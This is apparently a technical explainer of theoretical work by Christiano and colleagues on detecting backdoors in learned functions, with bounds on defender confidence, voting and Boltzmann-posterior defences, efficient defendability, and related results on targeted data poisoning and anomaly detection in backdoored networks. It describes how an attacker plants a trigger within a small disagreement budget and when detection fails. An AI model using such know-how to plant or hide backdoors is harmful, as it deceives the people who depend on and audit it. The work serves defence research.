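The same construction works for any class with $d \geq 2$. The attacker fixes in advance one function for each labelling of the shattered set, so the defender can't tell from a function's description whether it is the original or the replacement. The attacker gives probability ε to each of $d-1$ inputs and the rest to the last one, the common input, and the cap becomes $1 - (d-1)\varepsilon/2$. Without the common input to absorb the leftover probability, the attacker could spread the distribution evenly over all ten inputs, but then changing even one label would require $\varepsilon \geq 1/10$. Once ε reaches $1/(d-1)$, the attacker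 no longer needs the common input, and the defender can only guess.

For $d = 10$, the two halves of the theorem give these limits:

| ε | Guaranteed confidence | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.9985 | 0.99996 |
| 0.0001 | 0.985 | 0.9996 |
| 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.9955 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 (guessing) | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 (guessing) | 0.55 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the theorem only places the best confidence somewhere between 0.5 and 0.955. For rich classes, a useful guarantee requires a very tightly restricted attacker. If $d$ is a million, for example, guaranteeing 99% confidence requires $\varepsilon$ below about one in 1.5 billion, and each vote then uses roughly 300 million examples.

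For $d = 1$ the cap equals 1, which makes it trivial. It has to be trivial because some classes with $d = 1$ are perfectly safe, such as a class containing only a function and its negation. Switching between the two changes the output on every input, so for any ε below 1 the attacker never has a valid $f^*$. Hanneke and colleagues faced the same problem in their setting and excluded such classes by requiring two functions that agree on one input and disagree on another. Any class with at least three functions contains such a pair.

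The same argument works in the detection game. The attacker puts probability $\varepsilon$ on the input where the two functions disagree and the rest on the input where they agree, then picks one of the functions at random. The defender's probability of winning is then at most $1 - \varepsilon/2$. So the theorem's condition "as $d \to \infty$" is unnecessary for classes with three or more functions.

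### From poisoned data to rewritten functions

Hanneke and colleagues studied the same kind of targeted poisoning as Balcan and colleagues, by an attacker who may replace a share η of the training examples. One of their motivating cases is a loan applicant who tampers with the bank's training data to get his own application approved. They proved that the lowest error a learner can guarantee is $\Theta(d\eta)$, assuming that some function in the class labels the clean data perfectly. (With noisy labels the unavoidable extra error is larger, around $\sqrt{d\eta}$, as Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, showed.)

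The learner splits a training set of $N$ examples into about $7\eta N$ blocks, runs the one-inclusion strategy on each, and takes a majority vote. The attacker can replace only $\eta N$ examples, so it can corrupt about one block in seven, or at most one in six after rounding. A clean block of about $1/(7\eta)$ examples gives a wrong label with probability at most $7\eta d$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a sixth of the blocks would give a wrong label without an attack is at most $42\eta d$. Otherwise, fewer than a third are wrong even after the attack, so the majority vote is correct.

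In the detection game, altered labels enter the sample only when $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on a random input. No fixed budget limits the number of altered labels, so Christiano and colleagues had to add Hoeffding's inequality. However, the defender isn't limited to one training set and can draw fresh samples until the Hoeffding term is negligible. Unlike a learner that only outputs a label, the defender must also handle the heads case and avoid false alarms.

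Rewriting the function makes the attack more efficient because the attacker changes the label once and every later example agrees with it. An attacker who poisons data has to relabel every copy of the target input in the training set, and the number of copies varies between training sets. To leave a margin for this variation, Hanneke and colleagues gave each rare input a probability of only $\eta/2$ and obtained a lower bound of $\min(d\eta/32, 1/100)$.

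Like its predecessor, the voting defence never uses the rule that $f^*$ must belong to the class, since a sample that avoids the disagreements has honest labels whatever $f^*$ is. The attack on a shattered set stays inside the class. So for an unlimited defender facing the worst distribution, the rule helps by at most a constant factor.

### Is defence exactly as hard as learning?

Christiano and colleagues conclude that without computational constraints, defence is "exactly as hard as learning". One way to make this precise is to treat $1/\varepsilon$ as a number of examples. A learner with about $1/\varepsilon$ examples can predict a new label with an error of about $d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, and in the worst case cannot do better. A defender facing an attacker limited to $\varepsilon$ loses with probability between $(d-1)\varepsilon/2$ and $15d\varepsilon$. Doubling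 $d$ roughly doubles both of these bounds and the learner's error.

"Exactly" is too strong even for this comparison, because the defender's two limits differ by a factor of about 30, while the learner's optimal error is known up to a factor that tends to 1. Hanneke and colleagues left a similar gap in their own setting and listed it as an open problem.

A learner can reduce its error by collecting more examples. Against the attack on a shattered set, however, the defender's chance of losing is at least $(d-1)\varepsilon/2$ no matter how many examples it draws. The defender can do better only if the attacker is limited to a smaller $\varepsilon$. The theorem shows that the difficulty of both problems depends on the same number, $d$, but it doesn't turn a detection strategy into a learner.

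That shared dependence on $d$ relies on the attacker being free to choose the distribution. If the distribution is fixed as uniform, defending the ten-bit parity functions is much easier than learning them, even with unlimited computing time. Any two of these functions disagree on exactly half of the inputs, so an attacker with ε below 1/2 has no valid $f^*$, and a defender that accepts everything wins every game without looking at any examples. A learner needs about ten examples to identify the key. Five examples determine the labels of at most 32 of the 1,024 inputs, and the learner can only guess the rest.

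## Can an unlimited defender win without relearning the function?

The voting defence uses the given function $f'$ only as a source of labelled examples. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues analyse a defence that stays close to $f'$ itself. The defender draws one random function $h$ from the class, favouring functions that mostly agree with $f'$, and rejects if $h$ and $f'$ label the suspicious input differently. This works for every class, and its guarantee is only a logarithmic factor weaker than that of voting.

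### Drawing a function near the given one

The distance between two functions is the probability that they disagree on a random input:

$$|h - f'| = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[h(x) \neq f'(x)\right].$$

Before looking at $f'$, the defender fixes a *prior* $P$, a probability distribution over the functions in the class. It then draws $h$ from the *Boltzmann posterior* around $f'$,

$$Q_{f'}(h) \propto P(h)\, e^{-m|h-f'|}.$$

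The name comes from physics, where the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. The number $m$ is the *inverse temperature*, and it sets how fast the probability falls with distance. At $m = 0$ the defender ignores $f'$. If $m is very large, the defender almost always draws $f'$ itself, so it almost never rejects.

It also helps to think of $m$ as a number of examples. To make the draw, the defender can pick a candidate from the prior, compare it with $f'$ on about $m$ random inputs, and keep it only if the two agree on all of them. Otherwise it starts again with a new candidate. (If the number of inputs is itself random, with a Poisson distribution of mean $m$, a candidate survives with probability exactly $e^{-m|h-f'|}$.)

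For single-point functions with $n = 10$ and uniform inputs, any two functions are at distance $2/1024$. Let $\varepsilon$ equal that distance and $m = 512$, with a uniform prior. Then $f'$ has weight 1 and each of the other 1,023 functions has weight $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, so the defender draws $f'$ about once in 377 games. Usually the drawn function $h$ has its single 1 somewhere else and outputs 0 at the suspicious input. A backdoored function nearly always outputs 1 at its trigger, so the two disagree and the defender rejects. The defender wins about 99.7% of games, almost as many as with the rule designed for this class.

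### Close functions have close posteriors

Ideally the defender would draw from $Q_f$, the posterior around the original function. When the coin lands tails, the defender has only $f^*$, which the attacker built for a particular trigger, but this makes little difference to the draw.

Suppose $f$ and $f'$ are at distance at most $\varepsilon$. By the triangle inequality, the distances from any $h$ to these two functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so swapping one for the other changes the weight of $h$ by a factor of at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$. To turn weights into probabilities, the defender divides by their sum, which also changes by at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$. Therefore

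$$Q_{f'}(h) \leq e^{2m|f-f'|}\, Q_f(h) \quad \text{for every } h.$$

Since this bound holds for each function, it also holds for any set of functions, including the set of all functions that mislabel the trigger. The attacker can therefore raise the chance of drawing one of these functions by at most a factor of $e^{2m\varepsilon}$, however it fits $f^*$ to $x^*$.

What remains is the chance that a draw from $Q_f$ mislabels $x'$. This depends only on $f$ and $x'$, and $x'$ is a random input from $\mathcal{D}$ whichever way the coin lands. Averaged over $x'$, the chance is just the average distance from $h$ to $f$, so

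$$\Pr\left[h(x') \neq f(x')\right] \leq e^{2m\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q_f}|h - f|.$$

The defender wins whenever $h(x') = f(x')$, so the right-hand side bounds the defender's chance of losing. Increasing $m$ brings the draws closer to $f$ but gives the attacker more influence over them.

### How accurate is a typical draw?

A draw from $Q_f$ could still be far from $f$ if nearly all of the prior's probability is far away. Let $p$ be the probability that a function drawn from the prior gives $m$ random inputs the same labels as $f$. The appendix proves that

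$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q_f}|h - f| \leq \frac{1}{m}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{1}{p}\right],$$

where the expectation on the right is over the $m$ inputs.

Suppose first that $f$ is itself a random draw from the prior. Then the average of $\ln(1/p)$ is the entropy of the labelling, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and this is at most the logarithm of the number of possible labellings. The Sauer–Shelah lemma says that a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $m \geq d$ points in at most $(em/d)^d$ ways. For $d = 10$ and $m = 500$, that is about $2 \times 10^{21}$ labellings, out of $2^{500} \approx 3 \times 10^{150}$ conceivable ones. The average distance is therefore at most

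$$\frac{d}{m} \ln\frac{em}{d}.$$

With $m = 1/\varepsilon$, the attacker's factor $e^{2m\varepsilon}$ is the constant $e^2 \approx 7.4$. For $\varepsilon \leq 1/(2d)$, the defender's confidence is then

$$1 - O\left(d\varepsilon \log\frac{1}{d\varepsilon}\right).$$

This tends to 1 whenever $d\varepsilon$ tends to 0, the same condition as for voting.

Setting $m = 1/(2\varepsilon)$ gives slightly better constants. For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound on the chance of losing is about 18%, compared with 15% for voting. For $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, the bounds are 0.35% and 0.15%.

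### Choosing the prior

The attacker chooses $f$ in the game, so the defender cannot assume that $f$ is a typical draw from its prior, and a poorly chosen prior can fail badly. Consider threshold functions on 100-bit numbers with a uniform prior over the cut-offs, and suppose that inputs are drawn uniformly from the integers 0 to 1,023. Nearly every cut-off in the prior is far above 1,023. If the true cut-off is 512 and $m = 100$, these distant cut-offs outweigh all the nearby ones, and $h$ almost always outputs 0 on all of these inputs. The defender then raises a false alarm on half of all ordinary inputs, even though the VC dimension is only 1.

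Christiano and colleagues give two priors that avoid this. One is the prior that makes the labels of $m$ random inputs as unpredictable as possible, meaning that it maximises their entropy. At the maximum, no function can have an average $\ln(1/p)$ above the entropy, because moving a little probability onto that function would raise the entropy further. The bound from counting labellings therefore holds for every $f$ the attacker might choose. (The theorem is worded as an average over the prior, but its proof covers every $f$.)

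The other prior is easier to sample. The defender draws $m$ inputs from $\mathcal{D}$, picks uniformly at random one of the labellings of those inputs that the class allows, and takes any function that produces it. In the threshold example, 100 inputs have at most 101 labellings, so functions close to the true one get a reasonable share of the probability. This prior gives the same bound up to constants.

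The defender can also keep whatever prior it has and check the accuracy on the function in hand. For any $f$ within $\varepsilon$ of $f'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q_f}|h - f| \leq e^{2m\varepsilon}\left(\mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q_{f'}}|h - f'| + \varepsilon\right).$$

The appendix gives the exponent as $m\varepsilon$, but the posterior comparison it relies on gives $2m\varepsilon$. The defender can estimate everything on the right-hand side of the bound from its own draws and some random inputs. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $m = 500$, and the draws disagree with $f'$ on 1% of inputs on average. Draws around the original function would then be wrong on at most 3% of inputs, and the defender would lose at most about 5.6% of games, compared with 18% in the worst case for $d = 10$.

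### Why the logarithm stays

With $m$ examples, the best learner has error of about $d/m$, while the Boltzmann posterior with inverse temperature $m$ has worst-case error of about $(d/m)\log(m/d)$. (The appendix inverts both ratios.) Christiano and colleagues explain the difference by saying the posterior never "fully updates". It behaves as if some of its examples had wrong labels, so it never completely rules out a function.

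The single-point functions are a good example. With $n = 20$ there are about a million of them. A learner with six million uniform examples has almost certainly seen the input labelled 1, which identifies the function exactly. A Boltzmann posterior with $m$ equal to six times the number of inputs gives each wrong function $e^{-12}$, or about 0.000006, times the weight of the right one, but the million or so wrong functions together outweigh the right one by more than six to one.

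The general proof uses a class of roughly $(1/\gamma)^d$ functions whose pairwise distances are between $2\gamma$ and a constant times $\gamma$. For the average error to be as low as $\gamma$, at least half of the posterior probability must be on $f$. Whatever the prior, some function in the class has a prior probability of at most about $\gamma^d$. If $f$ is that function, each other function's distance from $f$ reduces its weight by a factor of only $e^{O(m\gamma)}$. So $f$ can outweigh the others combined only if $m\gamma$ is at least about $d\log(1/\gamma)$, which gives the logarithm in the bound.

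On heads, the defender's chance of losing is exactly this average error, so a tighter proof can't remove the logarithm at $m = 1/\varepsilon$. A larger $m$ would reduce the error on heads, but the factor $e^{2m\varepsilon}$ would then make the bound on tails too weak. The theorem does not establish whether the strategy would actually perform badly on tails, so a different analysis with a larger $m$ might still remove the logarithm.

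### When no function fits the data perfectly

In work first posted in June 2025, Chornomaz and colleagues used a learner of the same exponential form against targeted poisoning of a share $\eta$ of the training examples. The attacker knows both the test input and its label. The class may not contain a function that fits even the clean data perfectly, so they measure the *excess error*, which is the learner's error minus that of the best function in the class.

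Here the learner has to use randomness. Suppose all 10,000 training examples have the same input and their labels are fair coin flips. Any guess is then wrong half the time. The number of 1s is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who changes about 1% of the labels can usually tip a majority vote either way, which makes the vote nearly always wrong. Hanneke and colleagues had shown that every deterministic learner has this kind of weakness.

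The learner of Chornomaz and colleagues takes a small random subsample of its data and keeps one function for each way the class can label the subsample, much like the second prior above. From these $N$ functions it draws $h$ with probability proportional to $e^{-tL(h)}$, where $L(h)$ is $h$'s error rate on the remaining examples. Poisoning changes each probability by a factor of at most $e^{2t\eta}$, by the same argument as for the Boltzmann posterior.

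However, a constant factor is no longer good enough. In the detection game it multiplies an error that is already small, but if the best function is wrong 30% of the time, multiplying by 7.4 gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing. The learner therefore needs $t\eta$ to be small. The attacker's influence adds up to about $4t\eta$ to the error, and not always drawing the best function adds about $(\log N)/t$. Choosing $t$ to balance these two terms brings the excess error down to the unavoidable $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors. The constants are so large that the upper bound Chornomaz and colleagues prove, $36\sqrt{d\eta}\,\log(e/(d\eta))$, falls below 1 only when $d\eta$ is less than about four millionths.

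### Would this be more practical than voting?

The candidate-by-candidate draw is impractical in its exact form. With the prior that maximises entropy, $d = 10$ and $m = 500$, the guarantee is that it needs at most about $2 \times 10^{21}$ candidates on average before one survives.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless hope that approximations to their defence will take less computation than voting. Their defence needs only one draw, whereas voting has to relearn the function many times. An approximate draw could also start from the function the defender was given, for example by adding Gaussian noise to a neural network's weights. They think such methods may be more "mechanistic", meaning that they depend on how the function computes its output. Because the posterior hardly changes when $f^*$ replaces $f$, they also see some hope of detecting backdoors that were already in the original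 function.

These hopes are untested. The theorem doesn't cover noise in the weights, because a small change to the weights can alter a network's behaviour a lot or not at all, and the resulting distribution may not resemble a Boltzmann posterior with a good prior.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) ran the closest experiment so far in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They sample many slight variations of a network's trained weights and record how the loss on each input, which measures how far the network departs from its original answer, varies between them. They flag a new input if its loss doesn't rise and fall together with the loss on trusted inputs, whereas the Boltzmann defence checks for a changed answer.

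On backdoored image classifiers with 5% of the training data poisoned, their method averaged 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 means no protection and 1 is perfect. The best competing method scored 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, the scores were only 0.63 and 0.59. Their method needs a set of inputs that the defender already trusts, which the detection game doesn't provide. It is also much slower, taking 12 seconds per input on a language model with two billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods that use the network's internal activations.

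Keenan and colleagues also noticed that the loss on backdoored inputs tends to rise more when the weights change, and suggest that backdoors may be more fragile than ordinary behaviour. But this depends on how the weights change. *IBD-PSC* (2024) reports that when the defender scales up the parameters of an image classifier's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, predictions on poisoned images stay more consistent than predictions on clean ones.

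## Does being easy to learn make a class easy to defend, and the reverse?

Voting and the Boltzmann draw protect every class, but in general both take exponential time. If a fast algorithm can learn the class, however, the defender can use it to make the predictions for the vote, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The reverse is false, at least when programs have access to a shared source of random bits, because some classes are then trivial to defend even though no fast algorithm can learn them. The same is conjectured, but not proven, for ordinary programs and functions that are fast to compute.

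### What counts as an efficient defence

Definition 5.1 of Christiano and colleagues says that a class is *efficiently defendable* if there is a polynomial $p$ such that, for every $\delta > 0$ and every $\varepsilon$ with

$$0 < \varepsilon < \frac{1}{p(n, 1/\delta)},$$

some detection strategy running in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$ wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker limited to $\varepsilon$.

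The definition needs the upper limit on $\varepsilon$ because, once $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/(d-1)$, even a defender with unlimited computing power can do no better than guess against the attack on a shattered set. A definition that required a small $\delta$ at every $\varepsilon$ would exclude almost every class.

The running time may grow with $1/\delta$ but not with $1/\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a weaker attacker, so the defender shouldn't need more time. At $\varepsilon = 2^{-n}$, a strategy that took $1/\varepsilon$ steps would run in time exponential in $n$.

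A class with polynomial-length descriptions can fail Definition 5.1 only because the definition limits the defender's computing time. If the descriptions have $R$ bits, the VC dimension is at most $R$, and a defender who uses voting with no time limit loses less than a fraction $\delta$ of games whenever $\varepsilon < \delta/(15R)$.

The definition of efficient defendability lets any polynomial set the limit on $\varepsilon$, so an efficiently defendable class may be safe only against attackers who are far more restricted than a defender with unlimited computing time would need them to be. Suppose that $n$ and the VC dimension are both 100 and that $\delta$ is 1%. The unlimited defender can handle any $\varepsilon$ up to about $7 \times 10^{-6}$. A fast defender that needs $\varepsilon < \delta^3/n^{10}$ also satisfies the definition, but here that means $\varepsilon < 10^{-26}$. If inputs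 are uniform, the attacker could then change the output on only about 12,700 of the $2^{100}$ inputs.

### Putting a fast learner into the voting defence

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable (Corollary 5.2). The proof keeps the voting defence but replaces its slow part, the one-inclusion strategy, with the PAC learner. For each vote, the defender runs the learner on fresh examples, with the error and confidence parameters both set to $\delta/12$, and evaluates the resulting hypothesis at the suspicious input $x'$.

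With honest labels, the learner produces a bad hypothesis with probability at most $\delta/12$, and a good hypothesis is wrong at a random input with probability at most $\delta/12$. Each prediction is therefore wrong with probability at most $\delta/6$. This number takes the place of $d/m$ in the earlier proof. Let $m$ now be the number of examples the learner uses, and suppose $\varepsilon \leq 1/(5m)$, so that at most one sample in five, on average, contains a label the attacker has changed. With $r$ votes, the defender's chance of losing is at most

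$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot 2\cdot\frac{\delta}{6} + \frac{1}{2}\left(4\cdot\frac{\delta}{6} + e^{-r/200}\right) = \frac{\delta}{2} + \frac{1}{2}e^{-r/200}.$$

Once $r$ exceeds $200\ln(1/\delta)$, the last term is below $\delta/2$ and the total is below $\delta$. For $\delta = 1\%$ this takes 922 votes. Since $m$ is polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$, $p = 5m$ satisfies the definition.

The sample size now depends on $\delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$, so the defender no longer has to know $\varepsilon$ exactly, provided it is below the limit. The learner needs only enough examples for its own guarantee, and using fewer makes a spoiled sample less likely. The printed proof still requires $m > 1/(5\varepsilon)$, as in the unlimited case, but this is unnecessary and would mean exponentially many examples if $\varepsilon$ were $2^{-n}$.

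A single prediction would be enough to prove the corollary. With both parameters set to $\delta/4$ and $\varepsilon \leq \delta/m$, the defender loses at most $\delta/2$ of its games to the learner's errors on clean samples and at most $\delta/2$ to corrupted samples. Voting raises the tolerable $\varepsilon$ from roughly $\delta/m$ to roughly $1/(5m)$, which matters in practice but doesn't affect whether the class meets the definition, since the definition accepts any polynomial.

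### A backdoored conjunction

Conjunctions show the defence at work, with the learner that starts from all $2n$ conditions and deletes those that examples with label 1 violate. In his lecture notes, Kanade, in *Computational Learning Theory*, proves that

$$m = \frac{2n}{\tilde\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2n}{\tilde\delta}$$

examples are enough. The hypothesis can err only by keeping a condition that the true conjunction doesn't contain, and so by outputting 0 where the answer is 1. Call a condition harmful if a random input has label 1 and violates the condition with probability at least $\tilde\varepsilon/2n$. A harmful condition survives $m$ examples with probability at most $(1-\tilde\varepsilon/2n)^m \leq \tilde\delta/2n$. There are at most $2n$ harmful conditions, so all of them disappear with probability at least $1-\tilde\delta$. The harmless ones together cause an error of at most $\tilde\varepsilon$.

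With $n = 30$ and $\delta = 10\%$, both of the learner's parameters are 1/120. Each of the 461 votes uses about 64,000 examples, and the guarantee holds for $\varepsilon$ up to about $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$.

Suppose the attacker picks the uniform distribution and an original function $f$ that outputs 1 exactly when 20 particular bits have particular values. This happens on a $2^{-20}$ share of inputs, about one in a million, so $f$ almost certainly outputs 0 at the random trigger $x^*$. The attacker then picks any 20 bits and builds an $f^*$ that outputs 1 exactly when those bits match $x^*$. This $f^*$ outputs 1 at the trigger and disagrees with $f$ on at most a $2 \times 2^{-20}$ share of inputs, about $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$, which is within the limit. So the attacker has a valid $f^*$ for practically every trigger.

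The defender receives $f^*$ and $x^*$ and computes $f^*(x^*) = 1$. Only about 6% of its samples contain an example with label 1. On the other samples, the learner deletes nothing, so its hypothesis still requires bit 1 to be both 0 and 1. That hypothesis outputs 0 everywhere and disagrees with $f^*$ at the trigger.

One example with label 1 rarely changes this. The surviving conditions then describe that example exactly, so the hypothesis outputs 1 at the trigger only if the example is the trigger. The two already agree on 20 bits, and they agree on the other ten with probability 1/1,024. Nearly all of the votes are therefore 0, and the defender rejects. On heads, $f$ outputs 0 at almost every ordinary input, the votes are also 0, and the defender accepts.

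A 30-bit conjunction has a 60-bit description, so the VC dimension is at most 60. A defender with unlimited computation could therefore guarantee the same 90% for any $\varepsilon$ up to about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 35 times the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the fast defence can guarantee it.

The learner's hypothesis doesn't have to belong to the class, which matters for functions that are an OR of three conjunctions. Kanade shows that finding three conjunctions whose OR fits a set of examples is as hard as colouring a graph with three colours so that no two neighbours match. The reduction creates an example with label 1 for each vertex and one with label 0 for each edge, and three such conjunctions exist if and only if the graph has such a colouring. A fast learner that had to output three conjunctions would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which few computer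 scientists believe possible.

However, every OR of three conjunctions is also an AND of clauses with three conditions each, such as "bit 3 is 1, or bit 8 is 0, or bit 9 is 1". There are at most $(2n)^3$ such clauses, and the elimination method works on them just as it does on single conditions. Each vote needs only a label, so the defender can use this learner, and the class is efficiently defendable.

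The guarantee is weak for small inputs, though. At $n = 30$ there are 216,000 possible clauses, and with $\delta = 10\%$ the same calculation gives about 440 million examples per vote and a limit on $\varepsilon$ of about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$. Under the uniform distribution, an attacker held to that limit couldn't change even one of the $2^{30}$ inputs.

### Functions that no fast algorithm can learn

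Theorem 5.3 of Christiano and colleagues shows that the converse of the corollary fails in the *random oracle model*. In this model, every program can call a random oracle, an imaginary device that answers each string of bits with a fair coin flip and always gives the same answer for the same string.

Take all $n$-bit keys $K$ and define

$$f_K(x) = \text{RAND}(K \,\|\, x),$$

where $\|$ joins two strings. Each of these $2^n$ functions is a completely random table, but a program that knows the key can compute any entry with one call.

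About $2n$ random examples almost certainly identify the right key, because a wrong key agrees with all of them with probability about $2^{-2n}$ and there are only $2^n$ keys. But finding the right key takes too many oracle calls. Unless the learner or its hypothesis calls the oracle with the right key in front, the oracle's answers are independent of $f_K$, and any guess at a new input is right with probability $1/2$. Each call tests only one key, so at $n = 100$, a learner that made $10^{15}$ calls would find the right one with probability below $10^{-15}$.

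The paper's proof counts hypotheses instead. An algorithm that runs for $1.5^n$ steps can write down fewer than $2^{1.5^n}$ different hypotheses. By Hoeffding's inequality, each matches a random function on at least three quarters of the inputs with probability at most $e^{-2^{n-3}}$. This probability is so small that probably none of the hypotheses matches the function that well.

But the counting argument only works for hypotheses whose outputs are fixed before the oracle's random values are drawn. It doesn't cover hypotheses that call the oracle, including the program that computes $f_K$, which has no error. Ruling them out requires the argument about searching for the key.

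The defence accepts everything, so it never raises a false alarm and loses only if the coin lands tails and the attacker has found a valid $f^*$. Under the uniform distribution, the attacker has almost no chance of finding one. With $n = 20$ there are about a million inputs, and two random functions disagree on about 524,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 512. A pair that disagreed on only 1% of inputs would be about a thousand standard deviations below the average, and there are only about $2^{39}$ pairs, far too few for such a pair to be likely.

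### What if the attacker knows the oracle's answers?

The definition lets the attacker choose any distribution. A defender who always accepts loses more than $\delta$ of games only if the attacker has a valid $f^*$ for more than a $2\delta$ share of triggers. An input with probability above $\varepsilon$ can't be one of these triggers, because changing the output there would exceed the limit of $\varepsilon$. So to make this defender lose that often, the attacker must choose a distribution in which inputs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ make up more than $2\delta$ of the total probability.

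The printed proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that, for any fixed distribution of this kind and any two keys, the two functions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability below $e^{2-\delta/\varepsilon}$. There are fewer than $2^{2n-1}$ pairs of keys, so with $n = 100$, $\delta = 1\%$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the chance that at least one pair is this close is below $e^{-860}$.

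This calculation fixes the distribution before the oracle flips its coins, but in the game the attacker chooses $\mathcal{D}$ after the coin flips have determined the class. The attacker can therefore pick any two keys, put probability $\varepsilon$ on a single input where their functions disagree, and put the rest on inputs where they agree. This brings the two functions within $\varepsilon$ of each other whatever the oracle's answers are, so the printed argument doesn't establish what the theorem needs. The ITCS version by Christiano and colleagues has the same gap.

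The theorem still holds. One close pair helps the attacker only if the trigger is an input where the two functions disagree. To beat the defender, the attacker needs a valid $f^*$ for more than a $2\delta$ fraction of triggers, and a separate counting argument shows that this is almost never possible.

Let $V$ be the set of inputs for which the attacker has a valid $f^*$, and suppose that $V$ has probability above $2\delta$. Choose as few functions as possible, all within $\varepsilon$ of $f$, such that at every input in $V$ at least one of them disagrees with $f$. Call them $f_1, \dots, f_N$. Each one disagrees with $f$ on at most an $\varepsilon$ share of inputs, so together they cover at most $N\varepsilon$. Therefore

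$$N > \frac{2\delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

None of the $N$ functions is redundant, since otherwise a smaller set would have done. So each $f_i$ has some input $x_i$ where it disagrees with $f$ and all the others agree with $f$. With $N = 3$, the outputs might look like this:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $f_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $f_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

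Below the top row, the entries differ from $f$ only on the diagonal. Once the top row is known, the pattern dictates all $N^2$ of the other entries. The oracle decided each of them with its own coin flip, so any particular choice of keys and inputs produces the pattern with probability $2^{-N^2}$. There are $2^n$ choices for the key of $f$, at most $2^{nN}$ for the other keys and at most $2^{nN}$ for the inputs. The probability that the pattern occurs anywhere is therefore at most

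$$2^{2nN + n - N^2}.$$

For $N = 3n$ this is $2^{n-3n^2}$, which is $2^{-290}$ at $n = 10$. If $\varepsilon \leq 2\delta/(3n)$, an attacker who beats the defender must have more than $3n$ functions in the pattern, and any $3n$ of those functions form a smaller copy of the pattern. So for nearly every oracle, a defender who always accepts wins with probability at least $1-\delta$. The count doesn't depend on the distribution, so the attacker may choose the distribution after seeing all of the oracle's answers.

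(One can also find the pattern by drawing $3n$ triggers from $V$ at random and checking that no trigger's $f^*$ changes the output at another trigger. This works for $\varepsilon$ below $2\delta/(9n^2)$, which would also satisfy Definition 5.1.)

The same pattern appears in active learning, where the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, call the largest possible $N$ for a class its *star number* $s$. They study the share of inputs on which at least one function within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ disagrees with $f$, and their results imply that this share is at most $s\varepsilon$ for every distribution. So, for any class, a defender that always accepts loses at most a fraction $s\varepsilon/2$ of its games.

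For threshold functions, Hanneke and Yang calculate a star number of 2, which gives a bound of $\varepsilon$. This matches the earlier example, where a defender that accepted everything lost about 1% of games at $\varepsilon = 1\%$. Intervals have a VC dimension of only 2, but their star number on the real line is infinite because an interval can shrink around any single point, so a defender facing them can't just accept everything. The random-oracle functions have a star number below $3n$ with overwhelming probability, so the defender can accept everything for that class.

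### A backdoor in plain sight

Defending a class only because the attacker has no valid backdoor to insert is a little unsatisfying, so Christiano and colleagues modify the class to ensure that one always exists under the uniform distribution. Each function is now described by a key $K$, a special input $z$ and a value $y$. It outputs $y$ at $z$ and $f_K(x)$ at every other input $x$.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker keeps the key, moves the special input to the trigger $x^*$ and gives it the opposite of the original output. The new function differs from the original only at $x^*$ and possibly at the old special input $z$, so it is valid for $\varepsilon = 2/2^n$. Learning the class is as hard as before, since one exceptional input barely changes a learner's error.

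The defender can read the description and reject if $x'$ is the special input. If inputs are uniform, this raises a false alarm with probability $2^{-n}$. Christiano and colleagues describe the defence in this form. For other distributions, it needs the same kind of extra check as the rule for single-point functions, because a common special input would otherwise set off false alarms.

The defender can draw $k$ samples and reject only if $x'$ is the special input and is not among the samples. A valid trigger has probability at most $\varepsilon$, so the chance that it appears in the samples and the defender misses it is at most $k\varepsilon$. If the special input of an unmodified function has probability $q$, the false-alarm rate is $q(1-q)^k$. This is below $1/(2k)$ for every $q$, because a common input usually appears in the samples and a rare one is seldom the input under test. With $k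 = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the false-alarm rate is below 0.5%, and the defender misses at most 0.1% of the triggers that the attacker has made special.

The attacker has two other options, but neither helps much. If the trigger is $z$, the attacker can remove the existing exception. This is valid only if $z$ has probability at most $\varepsilon$, so the attacker can do it in at most an $\varepsilon$ fraction of games. The attacker can also switch to a different key and use the new special input to hide a disagreement. Each function can hide only one disagreement this way, so the counting argument still works with larger constants.

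In this class the defender has a real decision to make, but needs only one comparison of two strings and a modest number of samples to make it, whereas any learner would have to search through exponentially many keys. A fast defender can therefore sometimes do better than the learning-based defence of Corollary 5.2. Christiano and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived", and it works only because every function's description openly lists its exception.

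### Does the separation survive without a random oracle?

No real program can call a random oracle. One can instead flip all the coins in advance and let the functions read the results from a table. The counting arguments show that nearly every table gives a class that is easy to defend and hard to learn, so one can choose such a table and keep it fixed. The paper's count of hypotheses also applies unchanged, because hypotheses no longer have an oracle to call.

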